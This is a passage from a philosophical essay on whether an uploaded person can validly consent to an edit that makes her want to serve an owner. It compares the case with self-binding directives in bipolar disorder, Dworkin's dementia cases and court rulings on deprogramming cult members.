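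The best evidence of what patients think comes from *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021). In late 2017, the charity Bipolar UK sent a questionnaire to the 20,134 people on its mailing list, and 932 people who reported a professional diagnosis of bipolar disorder completed it. Of these, 77 per cent thought self-binding was definitely or probably a good idea, and 10 per cent thought it definitely or probably wasn't.

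The researchers then analysed the answers of 565 people who had clearly explained their views. Among them, 463 (82 per cent) were in favour, 37 were ambivalent and 65 were against. Of those in favour, 89 per cent said their thinking became distorted when they were ill. One wrote that when depressed or manic, "I'm a different person with different thoughts, feelings and reactions". Far fewer mentioned practical benefits such as a lower risk of suicide.

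About half of the opponents had practical worries, such as that a directive might be out of date by the time anyone used it. Two in five thought that what a person wants during an episode can be valid too. One person enjoyed being manic, got a lot done, and suspected that any psychiatrist would press for a directive to stop the mania.

These figures probably overstate support among patients generally. Only about 6 per cent of the mailing list responded, even counting carers, and people who like planning ahead may have been more likely to answer. The question also began by saying that some people think self-binding is a good idea. Most of the 565 were white British women, and many were well educated.

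More people also like the idea than use it. *Why have I not been told about this?* reports that in the same survey, 88 per cent wanted to plan their care in advance but 64 per cent had not done so. The Netherlands has had a law on self-binding since 2008. In the first year there were 18 directives, and a court authorised treatment under one only once, according to the Dutch health inspectorate's *Verslag van bevindingen met het instrument Zelfbinding*. By July 2022, Dutch prosecutors had 421 directives on record as still in force. In 2021 they received more than 17,000 requests for compulsory care, of which 31 were requests to act on a directive, up from 11 the year before. Nauta and Meynen (2025), in *Autonomy and compulsory care in the Netherlands*, still count the country among very few with such a law, and complain about how much paperwork the wider law on compulsory care creates.

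Ulysses contracts would give little support to an owner who cited them as proof that a person may bind her later self. Most of the patients in the survey wanted doctors to overrule them because they expected to be unable to think straight, but edited Nora thinks as clearly as she ever did. Scholten, Efkemann and colleagues (2023) say in *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* that overriding the refusal of a patient who still has the mental capacity to decide would be wrong. So if the edit wore off a little and a clear-headed Nora asked to leave, the rule for Ulysses contracts would favour letting her go.

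### Knowing what it will be like

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul imagines that you have a chance to become a vampire. All your friends who have done it say they love it and that you can't understand until you try. But becoming a vampire would change what you care about, so their enthusiasm is weak evidence that it would suit you as you are now. Paul argues that some real choices, such as whether to have a first child, are similar. You can't make them rationally in the usual way, by imagining each outcome and choosing the one you prefer, because you can't know what one of the outcomes is like until you have lived it, and by then your preferences may have changed.

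Nora's choice fits this description. She knows the terms of the contract, but she has never enjoyed obeying anyone and may be unable to imagine it. Hearing from contented servants would help her no more than hearing from vampires helps the person in Paul's example.

The patients in the survey were better placed because they knew from experience what they were like when ill and what they had regretted afterwards. Of the 565 who gave reasons, 62 per cent had been in hospital for their mental health at least once and 34 per cent had been detained. In the larger group, people who had experienced compulsory treatment were more likely to be interested in self-binding.

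Nora could get some experience of her own if the operator edited her for a week and then restored her old values, leaving her memories of the week intact. Nobody can try being a vampire this way. But by the end of the week she would probably beg him not to change her back. Like the Russian's wife, he would have to keep his promise to the original and ignore her pleas. Once restored, she might remember the week as worse than it was, as people may do with a colostomy after it has been reversed. She would still know far more than before, though a week of service can't show her what forty years would be like.

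Nora's consent can still count without a trial. Paul is asking whether such choices can be rational, and people can validly consent to things they haven't chosen rationally. We accept that first-time parents agreed to have a child, even though they couldn't know what it would be like. Paul suggests that one can choose a transformative experience to find out what it is like and who one will become. That would be an unusual reason to become somebody's servant, but Nora is entitled to it. Her ignorance counts much more heavily against the clause that stops her from leaving, because she can't know beforehand whether she will need to leave.

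### Who wanted the request

Undue influence is one of the few worries from the philosophical debate about self-binding that patients and professionals also raise. In the studies from Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom that Scholten and colleagues compared, people worried that relatives or professionals might pressure a patient into writing a directive to suit themselves. Few asked whether the earlier and later selves are the same person.

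They had some reason to worry. When the Inspectie voor de Gezondheidszorg examined the first 18 Dutch directives, four weren't written in the first person and seemed to be the work of the clinician rather than the patient. Of the nine patients who answered its questionnaire, four said the directive had been their own idea and four said it had been their psychiatrist's. This doesn't show that anybody was coerced, and a psychiatrist may suggest a directive because it will help the patient. But someone who asks an original to agree to be edited might gain a servant, which a psychiatrist who suggests a directive does not.

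Nora's operator controls the computer that keeps her running, so she might worry about being switched off even if he never threatens it. He could also first make a small edit that left her tired of independence, then wait for her to ask for the large one, in which case her consent would be manufactured. To rule this out, an outsider would have to examine her and what had been done to her before she signed, and someone who gained nothing from her signature would have to explain the alternatives. Scholten and colleagues recommend similar safeguards for patients, such as involving a relative they trust or a neutral party like a peer support worker.

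Pressure can also come from her situation. Suppose an upload is miserable in bondage, with no prospect of release. She might beg for an edit that would let her enjoy her work, and it might be cruel to refuse her. But she would be consenting only to being happier in bondage, not to the bondage itself. Like Enoch's third wife, she would be choosing sensibly between options that nobody should have limited her to. Giving a prisoner painkillers doesn't make the imprisonment just, and the edit wouldn't make her bondage just, even if she asked for the edit with a clear head.

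A free Nora who can't pay for the computing that keeps her running would be in a similar position. Poor people can validly agree to take unpleasant jobs. But the less able she is to refuse, the less her request can justify, and the owner is using it to justify holding her for life.

### Nobody left who wants to leave

A Ulysses contract also takes away the power to change one's mind, at least temporarily. According to *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives*, patients can't revoke one in the circumstances for which they wrote it, because otherwise it would be useless. But the patient can reconsider once the crisis passes. Gloeckler, Scholten and Biller-Andorno (2025), in *Differential treatment of individuals with mental health conditions in high-consequence decision-making*, explain that a Dutch directive must state how long the compulsory treatment may last and how long the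 document is valid. To revoke it, the patient must meet the same conditions as when she made it, including an assessment of her capacity. In 2008 the maximum length of treatment was six weeks.

Nora's edit has no such end. The contract forbids her to leave, and Mill would have called it void for that reason. Suppose the owner strikes out that clause. Nora can now leave whenever she likes, but she never will, because the edit removed her wish to. When someone who is free to leave a job stays, that is normally a sign that she is still willing, but Nora's staying mainly shows that the edit worked.

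The edit removes Nora's love of independence, which would have protected her. If her owner began to treat her badly, or sold her to someone worse, it would have moved her to complain or leave. Without it, she may put up with treatment that the original never had in mind when she signed. People often give up wishes for good without this risk. If an alcoholic asked a doctor to remove his craving permanently, nobody would say that he had lost something he needed, because the craving was no use to him.

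A more careful request could replace some of that protection. Nora could ask to be made to like the work but insist on keeping her dislike of cruelty. Like the Russian, she could give a friend the power to end the arrangement, whatever edited Nora says. Or she could agree to serve for five years, after which the operator would have to restore her old values and ask whether she wanted to go on. She would then be in much the same position as a patient between episodes. If the operator refused all of these conditions, she would have good reason to wonder what he was planning.

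### Signing for copies

Bradley and Saad point out that an emulation would take far less computing power to run than to develop, so an owner who buys one edited Nora will probably want more. The request might therefore include a line in which Nora consents on behalf of all her copies.

If Nora survives the scan, it is hard to see how her agreement could bind her upload. In Chalmers's example, Dave survives the scan that creates his upload. Chalmers thinks it natural to say that the biological man keeps Dave's possessions and friends, and that the upload doesn't have the same claim to them, although it presumably has some rights of its own. If the two are separate people, neither can sign away the other's freedom, just as one identical twin can't sign away the other's. Hardly anyone thinks Nora can bind somebody else, and we may doubt whether she can bind even her own later self.

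A copy's memory of signing doesn't by itself bind the copy, though the owner might argue that it does. An exact copy of a man who owes you money would remember borrowing it, but you still couldn't collect the debt twice. Perhaps a person who divides continues as both resulting people, so that each copy did sign. Each would then also have the original's right to reconsider, and the owner would have to deal with each separately.

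The operator would need to ask each copy before editing her, since her approval afterwards would add little. Like a copy of Ines, she may feel differently from the original once she is the one who has to serve, especially if the original Nora stays free and collects a fee. If she refuses, editing her is no better than what the operator did to Nora in the first place. Editing her before she wakes would only keep him from hearing her refuse. The fee also makes the original look uncomfortably like Kavka's couple, who had a child in order to sell it.

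### How far she may go

None of this shows that an upload can't validly ask for an edit. Adults may reshape their own characters, and we often admire them for it. People enter therapy to become less angry, or practise listening to opera until they enjoy it. If Nora may spend ten years training herself to enjoy being useful, it isn't obvious why she may not ask a technician to do it overnight. Forbidding it would give her less authority over her own mind than biological people have over theirs. Even if Dorsey is right that some such changes are imprudent, people are generally free to be imprudent. One patient in the survey by Gergel and colleagues said of their existing self-binding arrangement, "It gives back the power to me." Nora could sincerely say the same of her request.

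Ten years of training would give her chances to stop. Each year she would be slightly different, and she could judge the change so far by values that were still mostly her old ones. An overnight edit gives her no such chance, so she has reason to be careful. But competent adults can give up the chance to stop partway, as patients do when they agree to surgery under general anaesthetic.

Nora's right to reshape herself is a less convincing defence of the rest of her request, which is to hand the edited woman to an owner. She has authority over her future largely because it is her own, and a drastic edit weakens that connection. If the edit is small, she is still plainly the woman who signed, with most of her old values, and she may well want to leave one day. The owner would then have to hold a competent woman against her will. If the edit is large enough to ensure that she never wants to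 leave, it may change her so much that the original Nora had no right to commit the woman who woke up. A larger edit would therefore make the owner less likely to need force, but it would also weaken his only permission, the original Nora's consent.

He can avoid the problem by accepting less. If Nora freely asks for a modest edit, tries it first, and serves a fixed term that she can end early, her consent seems good enough for both the edit and the job. But she would not be consenting to bondage, because she could leave.

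## The original's values on record: what a comparison can show

An original who agrees to an edit beforehand leaves a signed request, whereas the Nora whom the operator edited by force left a refusal and a snapshot. The edited Nora disagrees with both, sincerely and with a clear head, and somebody has to decide how much the refusal and the snapshot should count. Doctors face a similar decision when a patient with dementia seems content with a life she once said she didn't want.

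### Margo

As a medical student, Andrew Firlik got to know Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease. *Advance Directives* (Carter, 2022) describes how Margo painted the same picture every day, read her mystery novel in seemingly random order, and didn't seem to remember anyone's name. Firlik thought she was one of the happiest people he had ever known.

In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin imagined that Margo, before she fell ill, had signed an advance directive, which is a set of written instructions for treating someone who can no longer decide for herself. In it, she refused life-saving treatment if she developed dementia. If she then needs such treatment, her doctors must either let a happy woman die or ignore what she decided about her own life.

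Dworkin thought they should follow the directive. He had already set out his argument in *Autonomy and the Demented Self* (1986). It begins with why we let people make bad decisions about their own lives. We let people smoke even when they think they shouldn't, and we let a patient refuse treatment so that somebody else can have it, so the reason can't just be that people usually know best what is good for them. Dworkin preferred what he called the integrity view, on which autonomy matters because it lets each of us shape a life around our own character and convictions. He thought that someone with serious dementia has lost this ability, even if she can still make some everyday choices. Margo last had it before her illness, so the decision she made then still stands. Dworkin called this "precedent autonomy".

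Dworkin tested the idea on a Jehovah's Witness who signs a document refusing blood transfusions, even if he later begs for one. In one version, the man needs blood and begs for it because he finds that he wants to live. Dworkin would give it to him, even if the man was sure to be appalled the next day, because he is still able to cancel his earlier decision. In another version, an accident has deranged the man, and he begs for blood that he will be appalled to have received once he recovers. Dworkin would withhold it out of respect for the man's autonomy, because in that state he is not able to cancel his earlier decision.

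Dworkin also thought the directive was good for Margo. He distinguished experiential interests, such as enjoying a meal, from critical interests, which come from a person's judgements about what makes her life good. A critical interest can outlast the person's awareness of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* gives the example of a sailor who cared about his wooden boat, which we could preserve for his sake after his death. Dworkin admitted that many people would be outraged at letting a patient die while she pleaded to live. He allowed that there might be good reasons to treat her despite her directive, but said that doing so would go against her autonomy.

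The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser disagreed, arguing in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995) that doctors should sometimes disregard directives to hasten death if the patient can still enjoy and take part in her life. Dresser had earlier pointed out that a decision made now can affect only the present and the future, so it should serve the patient as she is now. The healthy Margo also didn't know what living with dementia would feel like, or what treatments would exist. Many people live largely one day at a time, without the plan for a whole life that Dworkin's argument seems to assume.

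Agnieszka Jaworska (1999) takes a third position in *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, arguing that patients like Margo can have critical interests of their own. A woman who once prized her independence above everything may lose that commitment to Alzheimer's and still care deeply about her family. Carter lists three features that distinguish valuing something from just wanting it: the person thinks she is right to value it, her self-respect is tied to it, and it matters to her apart from any experience it gives her. A patient may be too confused to act on her values, but other people can help her do so. Jaworska thinks that as long as a patient can value things, her present values should guide her treatment.

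### Applying this to someone who has lost nothing

The original Nora refused the contract, but edited Nora is just as competent. Her owner could therefore compare her to a competent Jehovah's Witness who begs for a blood transfusion he had earlier refused, since a competent person is free to change their mind.

The Witness, however, changed his own mind. Under Dworkin's rule, an earlier decision holds unless the person revised it while he was still in charge of his life, and Nora was not in charge of hers when the operator paused her and rewrote what she cared about. On the integrity view, this matters partly because autonomy is supposed to let each of us be what we have made of ourselves, as far as possible, but edited Nora wants to serve because the operator made her want to.

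Dworkin also tentatively suggests that someone may have lost the capacity for autonomy if her choices are radically discontinuous with her earlier values. This test would disqualify edited Nora, but also many religious converts, so Nora's defenders would do better not to rely on it.

Precedent autonomy also requires an actual decision about the circumstances the person is now in, and Dworkin says it isn't enough to guess from her habits what she would have decided. The original Nora refused to serve, but she never said what should happen if somebody made her want to. An upload who was worried about this could leave a directive that nobody may hold her to a contract she signs after an edit she didn't authorise. Edited Nora would lose only the power to bind herself under such a directive, which is far less than Margo, who stands to lose her life under hers.

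Dresser's approach favours edited Nora's present interests, and it seems a good reason not to force her out of work she enjoys for the sake of values she no longer holds. But it does little to justify the contract, because someone concerned only with Nora's interests from now on would want her to be able to leave if the work or the owner changed. Dresser's point about ignorance is also fair, since the original had never tried serving anyone, but the operator could have addressed that by offering her a trial.

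By Jaworska's standard, edited Nora's values count. She thinks she is right about service, takes pride in it and cares about doing it well for its own sake. But Jaworska was asking which values a carer should follow when the carer did not cause the patient's dementia, whereas Nora's owner needs her values to justify holding her. Dementia also tends to leave a person with some of her earlier values, while an editor can add values she never had.

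Hawkins (2014), in *Well-Being, Time, and Dementia*, uses a case like Margo's to argue that past desires have no bearing on what is good for someone now. In that case, Rupina signed the same sort of directive, knowing that some people with dementia are happy. She now has Alzheimer's, enjoys most of her days and is afraid of dying. Hawkins thinks antibiotics would be best for her if she caught pneumonia. A competent adult's desires are often a good guide to her welfare, but she can get what she wanted and be no better off. Hawkins leaves open whether doctors should follow the directive anyway, out of respect for Rupina's autonomy. If Hawkins is right about past desires, a court can't use the snapshot to find out what would be good for edited Nora and would need some other reason to consult it.

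### Evidence and authority

Dworkin noticed that people can treat an old directive either as evidence of what the patient wants now, which they can drop if she turns out to want something else, or as a decision that binds them whatever she wants. The snapshot is poor evidence of what edited Nora wants, since she can tell the court that herself, but it is much better evidence of what the operator did.

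A court can use the snapshot of Nora's original values to find out what changed. The comparison would expose an operator who falsely claimed that she had always wanted to serve. It would also show how much he had altered, including whether he had replaced the standards by which she now approves of the edit. But a difference between the snapshot and Nora a year later doesn't prove that the edit caused it, because a year of service might also have changed her.

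A court could also use the snapshot to apply Christman's test, which asks whether a person would have resisted a desire as it formed. Carter's discussion of Margo shows that the answer can depend on which version of the person is asked. Carter borrows Christman's later idea that a preference is authentic if the person wouldn't feel alienated from it on reflection, and lets somebody else reflect on Margo's behalf. She asks what Margo would think as she is now, if she could also reflect, rather than what she would have thought before her illness. Carter concludes that Margo would hardly reject her own contentment, so the doctors should treat her. If a court questioned edited Nora in the same way, it would uphold the contract, because she can already reflect and is happy with what she finds.

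But Carter's reason for ignoring the healthy Margo doesn't apply to the original Nora. Dementia has no cure, so Margo would have dementia in every situation in which she could actually reflect on her wish to live. Carter thinks it doesn't matter how she would feel in situations that can't come about. She takes a different view of the delirious Witness, because his delirium will pass. Nora without the edit is also possible, since someone could start the snapshot today. And Christman requires reflection free from manipulation, which edited Nora can't offer. So a court has good reason to put Christman's question to the original. Her answer would establish that she would have resisted, but not that she was right to or that nobody had tampered with her before the snapshot.

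The record also bears on Pettigrew's objection that Enoch's criterion is circular, since whether a society is unjust may depend partly on whether its members' preferences are adaptive in the bad way, and vice versa. The snapshot can confirm that the edit was against the original's will, whatever we think of the preferences the edit produced. But the snapshot can't show by itself that the edit was unjust. An upload who enjoyed tormenting people would also object to an edit, and a snapshot would record his objection too. To call Nora's edit unjust, we also need the moral premise that people have a right not to have their values rewritten against their will. That premise avoids the circle because it doesn't depend on whether the new values are bad.

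The comparison works only if the record predates the influence in question. Pettigrew imagines a gay man, brought up in a religious community that abhors his sexuality, who comes to prefer relationships with women. The man also prefers having that preference, and so on at every level. A snapshot of him at twenty-five would record the adapted preferences, while one from early childhood would contain no romantic preferences to compare.

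Treating the original's wishes as authoritative goes much further than using the snapshot as evidence. A court could conclude from the snapshot that the operator manufactured Nora's consent, and refuse to enforce the contract, without letting the original decide where the edited Nora should live or what work she should do.

### Reading, inspecting and asking

The least intrusive way to consult the record is to read what the original said and wrote, since this doesn't require waking anyone. Her refusal is presumably in the operator's logs, and she may have told friends why she refused. But the court can learn only her views on questions that someone happened to ask her, and people don't always say what they think to a company that controls the computer they run on.

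An expert could instead examine the snapshot without running it. Comparing it with a copy of edited Nora would show where the two files differed, but many of the differences might come from ordinary experience, like hearing a new song or learning a colleague's name. To pick out the ones that mattered, the expert would need to know how a brain encodes something like a love of independence. An operator who edited by trial and error may not know this. Inspection is also a serious invasion of privacy, since the file contains all of the original's thoughts and memories.

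Running the snapshot and asking the original Nora would give the best answers. She could respond to questions nobody had thought of, read edited Nora's account of her happy year, and say whether any of the operator's arguments changed her mind. If she still refused, the court would know it wasn't for lack of information.

But the woman from the snapshot would be a second woman, with a great deal at stake. She would remember having just refused a contract. She would learn that a year had passed, that the operator had rewritten her, and that someone with her name and memories was happily working for a stranger. She might want her friends and savings back, which would give her a motive to say whatever would discredit edited Nora. She would also want to know what would happen to her after the hearing.

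The court would have to give her a decent answer about what happens to her after she testifies. Switching her off then would treat her rather like the short-lived copies of Emma that OpenMind makes to solve one part of a problem. Bradley and Saad point out that saving backups of an emulation may reduce wrongful destruction only by adding to wrongful creation, and ask what would guarantee that nobody eventually destroys the backups. If the court wakes her, it should be ready to let her go on living. It should also settle the questions beforehand and, if possible, wake her only once, because a party who could restart her repeatedly could continue until she gave an answer he wanted.

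### A control copy

The longer edited Nora lives, the harder it is to tell what the edit did to her, because people change in five years anyway. A scientist would want a control, someone as similar as possible who didn't have the treatment, and an upload can have a nearly perfect one.

Suppose the operator left Nora running and free, and edited only a copy. Five years later, a psychologist gives both women a questionnaire and compares their answers with those Nora gave on the day of the snapshot. The scores below, out of 100, are invented.

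| | At the snapshot | Edited copy, five years on | Unedited Nora, five years on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willingness to serve for life | 10 | 85 | 22 |
| Importance of independence | 90 | 25 | 70 |
| Ambition | 80 | 40 | 42 |

The edited copy's willingness to serve rose by 75 points. It also rose by 12 in the unedited woman, perhaps because she grew tired of making decisions. Subtracting those 12 points leaves 63 that are due to the edit or its consequences. Independence fell by 65 points in the edited copy and by 20 in the unedited woman, which leaves 45. Ambition fell by almost the same amount in both, 40 points in the edited copy and 38 in the unedited woman. Anyone who compared the edited copy only with the snapshot would have blamed the operator for the whole drop in ambition, though nearly all of it would have happened without the edit.

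A single control can mislead, because the unedited Nora might have had an unusually good or bad five years. If there were ten unedited copies and their willingness to serve ranged from 12 to 35, a score of 85 would almost certainly not be due to chance, but a two-point gap in ambition easily could be. But nobody should create ten people just to make the comparison more reliable.

The edited copy has also served for five years and the control hasn't, so the 63 points include any effect of that service. To remove this effect, the experimenter would have to make the control serve on the same terms without her agreement, which is the wrong he was trying to measure.

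A court can judge the signature without a five-year control. Suppose there is also a snapshot from just after the edit, before the edited copy has had any new experiences, and it shows her willingness to serve already at 80. Nothing else has had time to affect her, so the edit accounts for the whole 70-point rise. This comparison is the one that bears on her consent, because she signed almost immediately.

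The control is more useful for answering an owner who claims that Nora would eventually have agreed to serve without the edit. Enoch's criterion does not rule out this excuse. In the example, after five years of freedom, the unedited woman is slightly more willing to serve than before, but she would still refuse.

### Glad he did it

The operator might reply that edited Nora is glad he edited her, and that he could predict she would be. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, examines arguments of this kind about one's own choices. Some seem perfectly good. For example, Harman was deciding whether to work on a paper or go to a film, realised that she would be glad the next day if she had worked, and concluded that she should work.

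But the same reasoning would justify taking a drug that led you to make terrible choices and kept you happy with them. Harman sets such cases aside, because the later gladness is unreasonable, and asks whether the reasoning works when the gladness is reasonable. She imagines a fourteen-year-old girl who is considering having a baby. If the girl has the baby, she will love the child and won't wish she had waited. Her feelings will be reasonable, but they seem a bad argument for getting pregnant at fourteen. If she waits and has a child later, she will be glad of that too, so the reasoning would support both waiting and not waiting.

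Harman suggests that the reasoning depends on the principle that, roughly, if you can reasonably expect to have a reasonable preference in future, and you won't be in a worse position to judge by then, you should have that preference now. She rejects this principle because the young mother's preference depends on her love for a particular child, and at fourteen she has no such child to love.

The operator therefore can't justify the edit by pointing to edited Nora's gladness, whether or not it is reasonable. If it isn't, she is like the person who took the drug. If it is, because she now has work and people she loves, it still doesn't follow that he should have edited her. He also can't assume that she is now in as good a position to judge as the original, because they disagree partly about whether the edit damaged her judgement about independence.

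He was also deciding for somebody else. Howard (2015), in *Transforming Others*, discusses a supposedly true story about an old clown from the Fratellini family whose father broke his legs in childhood so that he would walk comically. The clown blessed his father for it. Howard thinks the father was plainly wrong, even if he could have predicted his son's gratitude. His mistake was to consider only how his son would feel if he went ahead. Howard argues that a person's future attitudes can help justify what we do to her, but only if we look at all the relevant futures, including those in which we decide differently.

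A vaccination passes this test easily, because the vaccinated child will probably be glad of it later, and a child who catches the disease will probably wish her parents had vaccinated her. Nora's edit fails because, although edited Nora is glad of it, the unedited woman isn't sorry she missed it and would be horrified to hear what the operator had been planning. For most decisions we can only guess how people would have felt if the choice had gone the other way, but here the court could ask the unedited woman.

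### What may be wrong with the record

An old snapshot can be out of date, and a value doesn't gain authority just by being older. At eighteen, Carter sang in a band and was certain her life would be incomplete without a chance at a career in music. Later she realized how bad the music was. Her younger self would probably have been appalled, but nobody thinks a snapshot of her at eighteen should overrule her now. She adds that we wouldn't think white supremacists had lost anything valuable if they gave up their views after seeing the evidence against them.

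This is a good objection to treating the original as the real Nora. But Carter changed by having new experiences and thinking about them, and the operator didn't leave Nora to do that. The objection is also weaker the sooner she signed after the snapshot, because she had less time to outgrow her values and could hardly have done so while switched off.

The original may have refused the contract because she looked down on people who serve others, in which case edited Nora is right to find this embarrassing. Or the original's values may have been adaptive, if she grew up among people who taught her to be ashamed of needing anyone. Either would be a reason not to take the original as a guide to how Nora should live.

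But neither makes her refusal ineffective. A man who turns down a job out of snobbery hasn't agreed to do it. Doubts about the original's values matter much more if she said yes. If a snapshot showed that she had gladly accepted bondage after a childhood of abuse, the court would have to ask whether that earlier consent was any better than edited Nora's. In this respect, a valid refusal requires much less than valid consent.

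The most practical problem is that the operator may have the only copy of the snapshot. He could delete it, or he could edit it the same way he edited Nora and then invite the court to wake it. The judge would meet two women who both wanted to serve, and might conclude that the edit had changed nothing.

To prevent this, someone independent could keep a copy from the day of the scan. It would be easier to keep only a digital fingerprint of the file, a short code that anyone can calculate from it and that would almost certainly change if a single digit did. A matching fingerprint would show that the file hadn't changed since the fingerprint was taken, but not that nobody had edited her before the file was made, so the file's date matters a great deal.

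An independent keeper could also do harm. Whoever has the file can start, copy or search it, and the woman in it can't object while she is switched off. Like Pettit, Carter thinks nobody is free while subject to another person's arbitrary will, and the keeper's will could be as arbitrary as the operator's. The original would be safer if the keeper couldn't open the file without a court order and the operator couldn't open it at all.

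If the operator has destroyed the snapshot, someone might try to rebuild her from brain scans, recordings, her writings and other people's memories of her, a method Chalmers discusses. The result would be much worse evidence than a snapshot, because whoever filled in the gaps would partly decide how she answered. The court might do better to read her old letters and count the deletion against the operator.

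### One woman or two

The operator would not gain much by objecting that the court is comparing two different people, whether edited Nora is the woman who refused, with new values, or somebody else with that woman's memories.

If the edited woman is the same person as the original, the refusal on record is her own. She is entitled to change her mind, but here the operator changed it because he didn't like her decision. If she is a different person, her signature can't bind the original any more than a stranger's could, and the operator has ended or suspended one person's life to make another who would say yes.

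The second answer is also a problem for the original's defenders. Dworkin relied on his view that a person survives even the most serious dementia, and said he would have to give up many of his conclusions if she didn't. If edited Nora is a new person, the original has no more right to run her life than a stranger does. Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock thought that someone who turned into a new being might keep a sort of property right over it, as people have some say over their own corpses, but only if the new being was no longer a person. Edited Nora plainly is a person, so the validity of her contract would have to depend on her own consent, as it would for a servant made to order.

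Philosophers are unlikely to settle which answer is right before a court has to decide. Chalmers cites a 2009 survey of 931 professional philosophers in which 34 per cent favoured a psychological theory of personal identity and 17 per cent a biological one. Even a psychological theory leaves the answer unclear, because edited Nora has kept all her memories but lost much of what she cared about.

Closest-continuer theories hold that a person survives as whoever is most closely related to her later on. While the snapshot stays on the disk, edited Nora may well be the original's closest continuer. If someone starts the snapshot on another computer, the woman who wakes up will be closer, and edited Nora could stop being Nora without anything in her changing. Chalmers notes that some people find it unacceptable for survival to depend on outside facts like this. He also considers treating such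 cases as fission, in which one person continues as two. Both women could then look back on the refusal as theirs, and the court would have to decide how to divide one woman's rights between them.

Jeff McMahan, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his view, treats the matter as one of degree. He thinks that even within one life, the concern that earlier and later selves should have for each other weakens as the psychological ties between them weaken. A small edit would leave the original with a strong interest in what happens to edited Nora, and a drastic one would leave her with rather little. This seems a sensible way to decide how much weight to give the original's wishes, but it would be perverse if the operator could reduce her claim against him by changing her more.

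A court can still use the snapshot as evidence of what the operator changed, whether or not edited Nora is the same woman as the original. Identity matters more if edited Nora asks the court to delete the snapshot because she finds its existence painful. She has some claim to decide if the original is her own past self. But if the original is somebody else, the snapshot may be the original's only chance of waking up, and edited Nora has no right to give that away.

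## Undoing the edit: what cult deprogramming shows

If a court examines the snapshot and concludes that the operator manufactured Nora's consent, it still has to decide what to do about a woman who is happy where she is. American families thought they faced much the same problem in the 1970s and 1980s, when their adult children joined new religious groups and said they wanted to stay. Many parents believed the groups had brainwashed their children, so that a convert's wish to stay was no more her own than edited Nora's wish to serve. Some hired deprogrammers, who seized converts, shut them in with relatives and former members, and argued with them for days to get them to give up the faith.

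### Five members of the Unification Church

In 1977 the parents of five members of the Unification Church, which followed the Korean preacher Sun Myung Moon, tried to have their children deprogrammed legally. All five were over 21, but California law let a judge appoint a conservator, a kind of guardian, for an adult who was "likely to be deceived or imposed upon by artful or designing persons". The parents asked to be appointed for thirty days. Their lawyer argued that the Church had used hunger, lack of sleep, isolation, fear and guilt on the five, as captors had on American prisoners in the Korean War.

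The hearing lasted more than two weeks. The parents' psychiatrist, who had interviewed each member for a little over an hour, reported short attention spans, poor memories and a fixed, childlike smile. He accepted that one of them, Barbara Underwood, had no mental disorder by standard diagnostic criteria. A psychologist for the other side gave each of the five members three tests and found nothing wrong with them. The members testified that nobody had held them by force. Leslie Brown had left the group, thought about it for four days and gone back. The trial judge ruled for the parents, explaining, "I could see the love here of a parent for his child".

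The members appealed, and their case became *Katz v. Superior Court* (1977) in the California Court of Appeal. While the appeal was pending, the judges barred the parents from using anyone to change their children's beliefs, and the members' lawyers soon complained that the parents were disobeying. Within about two weeks, Underwood, Brown and Jacqueline Katz had dropped their appeals and agreed to the conservatorships. The lawyers told the court they couldn't find out whether Underwood had done so freely.

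The parents presumably thought that the three women had come to their senses, and the Church could say that the parents had done exactly what they accused the Church of doing. The women's new statements couldn't settle who was right, just as edited Nora's approval can't show that the operator improved her.

The court set aside the orders against the two members who were still appealing. It thought the words about artful and designing persons might make sense when applied to someone losing property, but were too vague for "the world of ideas", where advertisers and salesmen try to influence everyone. It also held that the law didn't allow anyone to take away an adult's liberty for treatment unless she was gravely disabled, meaning unable to provide for basic needs like food and shelter. Finally, it held that the orders violated the members' religious freedom, since a judge could hardly decide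 whether faith or coercion had changed someone's life without judging the faith.

The ruling did not depend on finding that the members had joined freely. The judges said that reasonable people could disagree about the parents' experts, and that the testimony, if believed, supported a finding of brainwashing. They still refused to let parents treat adults by force without the safeguards of mental health law, saying that allowing it would "license kidnaping for the purpose of thought control". Their reasoning therefore counts against changing Nora back by force, even though the evidence that someone tampered with her is much stronger.

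### Agreeing on the fourth day

Other families acted without asking a judge first. In May 1976 Susan Jungclaus Peterson, a 21-year-old student who belonged to a group called The Way, expected her father to drive her home from college. Instead he took her to a house in Minneapolis where a deprogrammer was waiting. For two days she mostly lay curled up, crying and plugging her ears. Then her manner changed completely. She went roller-skating, played softball in a park and flew to Ohio with a former cult member, passing police officers and airport guards without asking them for help.

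After sixteen days, her parents asked her to sign a document releasing them from liability. She refused, stepped outside and waved down a police car. She went back to The Way and her fiancé, who was also a member, and then sued.

In *Peterson v. Sorlien* (1980), the Minnesota Supreme Court upheld a jury's decision that nobody had falsely imprisoned Peterson. The court reasoned that The Way might have impaired her ability to consent and that she seemed to have recovered it after three days of deprogramming. Because she then went along willingly, the court treated her later agreement as "dispositive" for the first three days too. The jury did find two women liable for deliberately causing her emotional distress, including the deprogrammer, Kathy Mills, who had to pay $6,000 in punitive damages.

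This rule would help Nora's operator. He too could say that his subject was impaired when she objected, that she recovered, and that her later approval covers what he did to her. But the rule works only if a court already knows which state is the impaired one. In Peterson's case, the evidence was that she had become "like her old self" during the deprogramming. By the time of the lawsuit she had changed her mind again, and the judges gave more weight to her earlier behavior, such as playing softball, than to her later objection. In Nora's case, resemblance to an old self would count against the operator, because he made her less like the woman who had refused.

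A federal judge in the same state took a stricter view four years later. Deprogrammers had seized William Eilers, who was 24 and on crutches, outside a clinic where his pregnant wife had an appointment. They handcuffed him to a bed for at least two days in a building with boarded-up windows. After several days he seemed to accept the deprogramming, but he later said he had been pretending. He jumped from a car at his first chance to escape.

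In *Eilers v. Coy* (1984), a federal district judge in Minnesota held the deprogrammers liable for false imprisonment. He said that many people would pretend to consent in such circumstances, and distinguished Peterson's case because she could have left. The deprogrammers had planned to keep Eilers for a week whether or not he agreed. Their good motives did not excuse them, and neither did their claim that he was suicidal, since they had never tried to take him to the police or a doctor.

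The deprogrammers had seized Sandy too. She stayed with them, never went back to the group, and divorced her husband, who remained a member. If we trusted whatever people say after deprogramming, we would have to approve of her seizure and condemn his.

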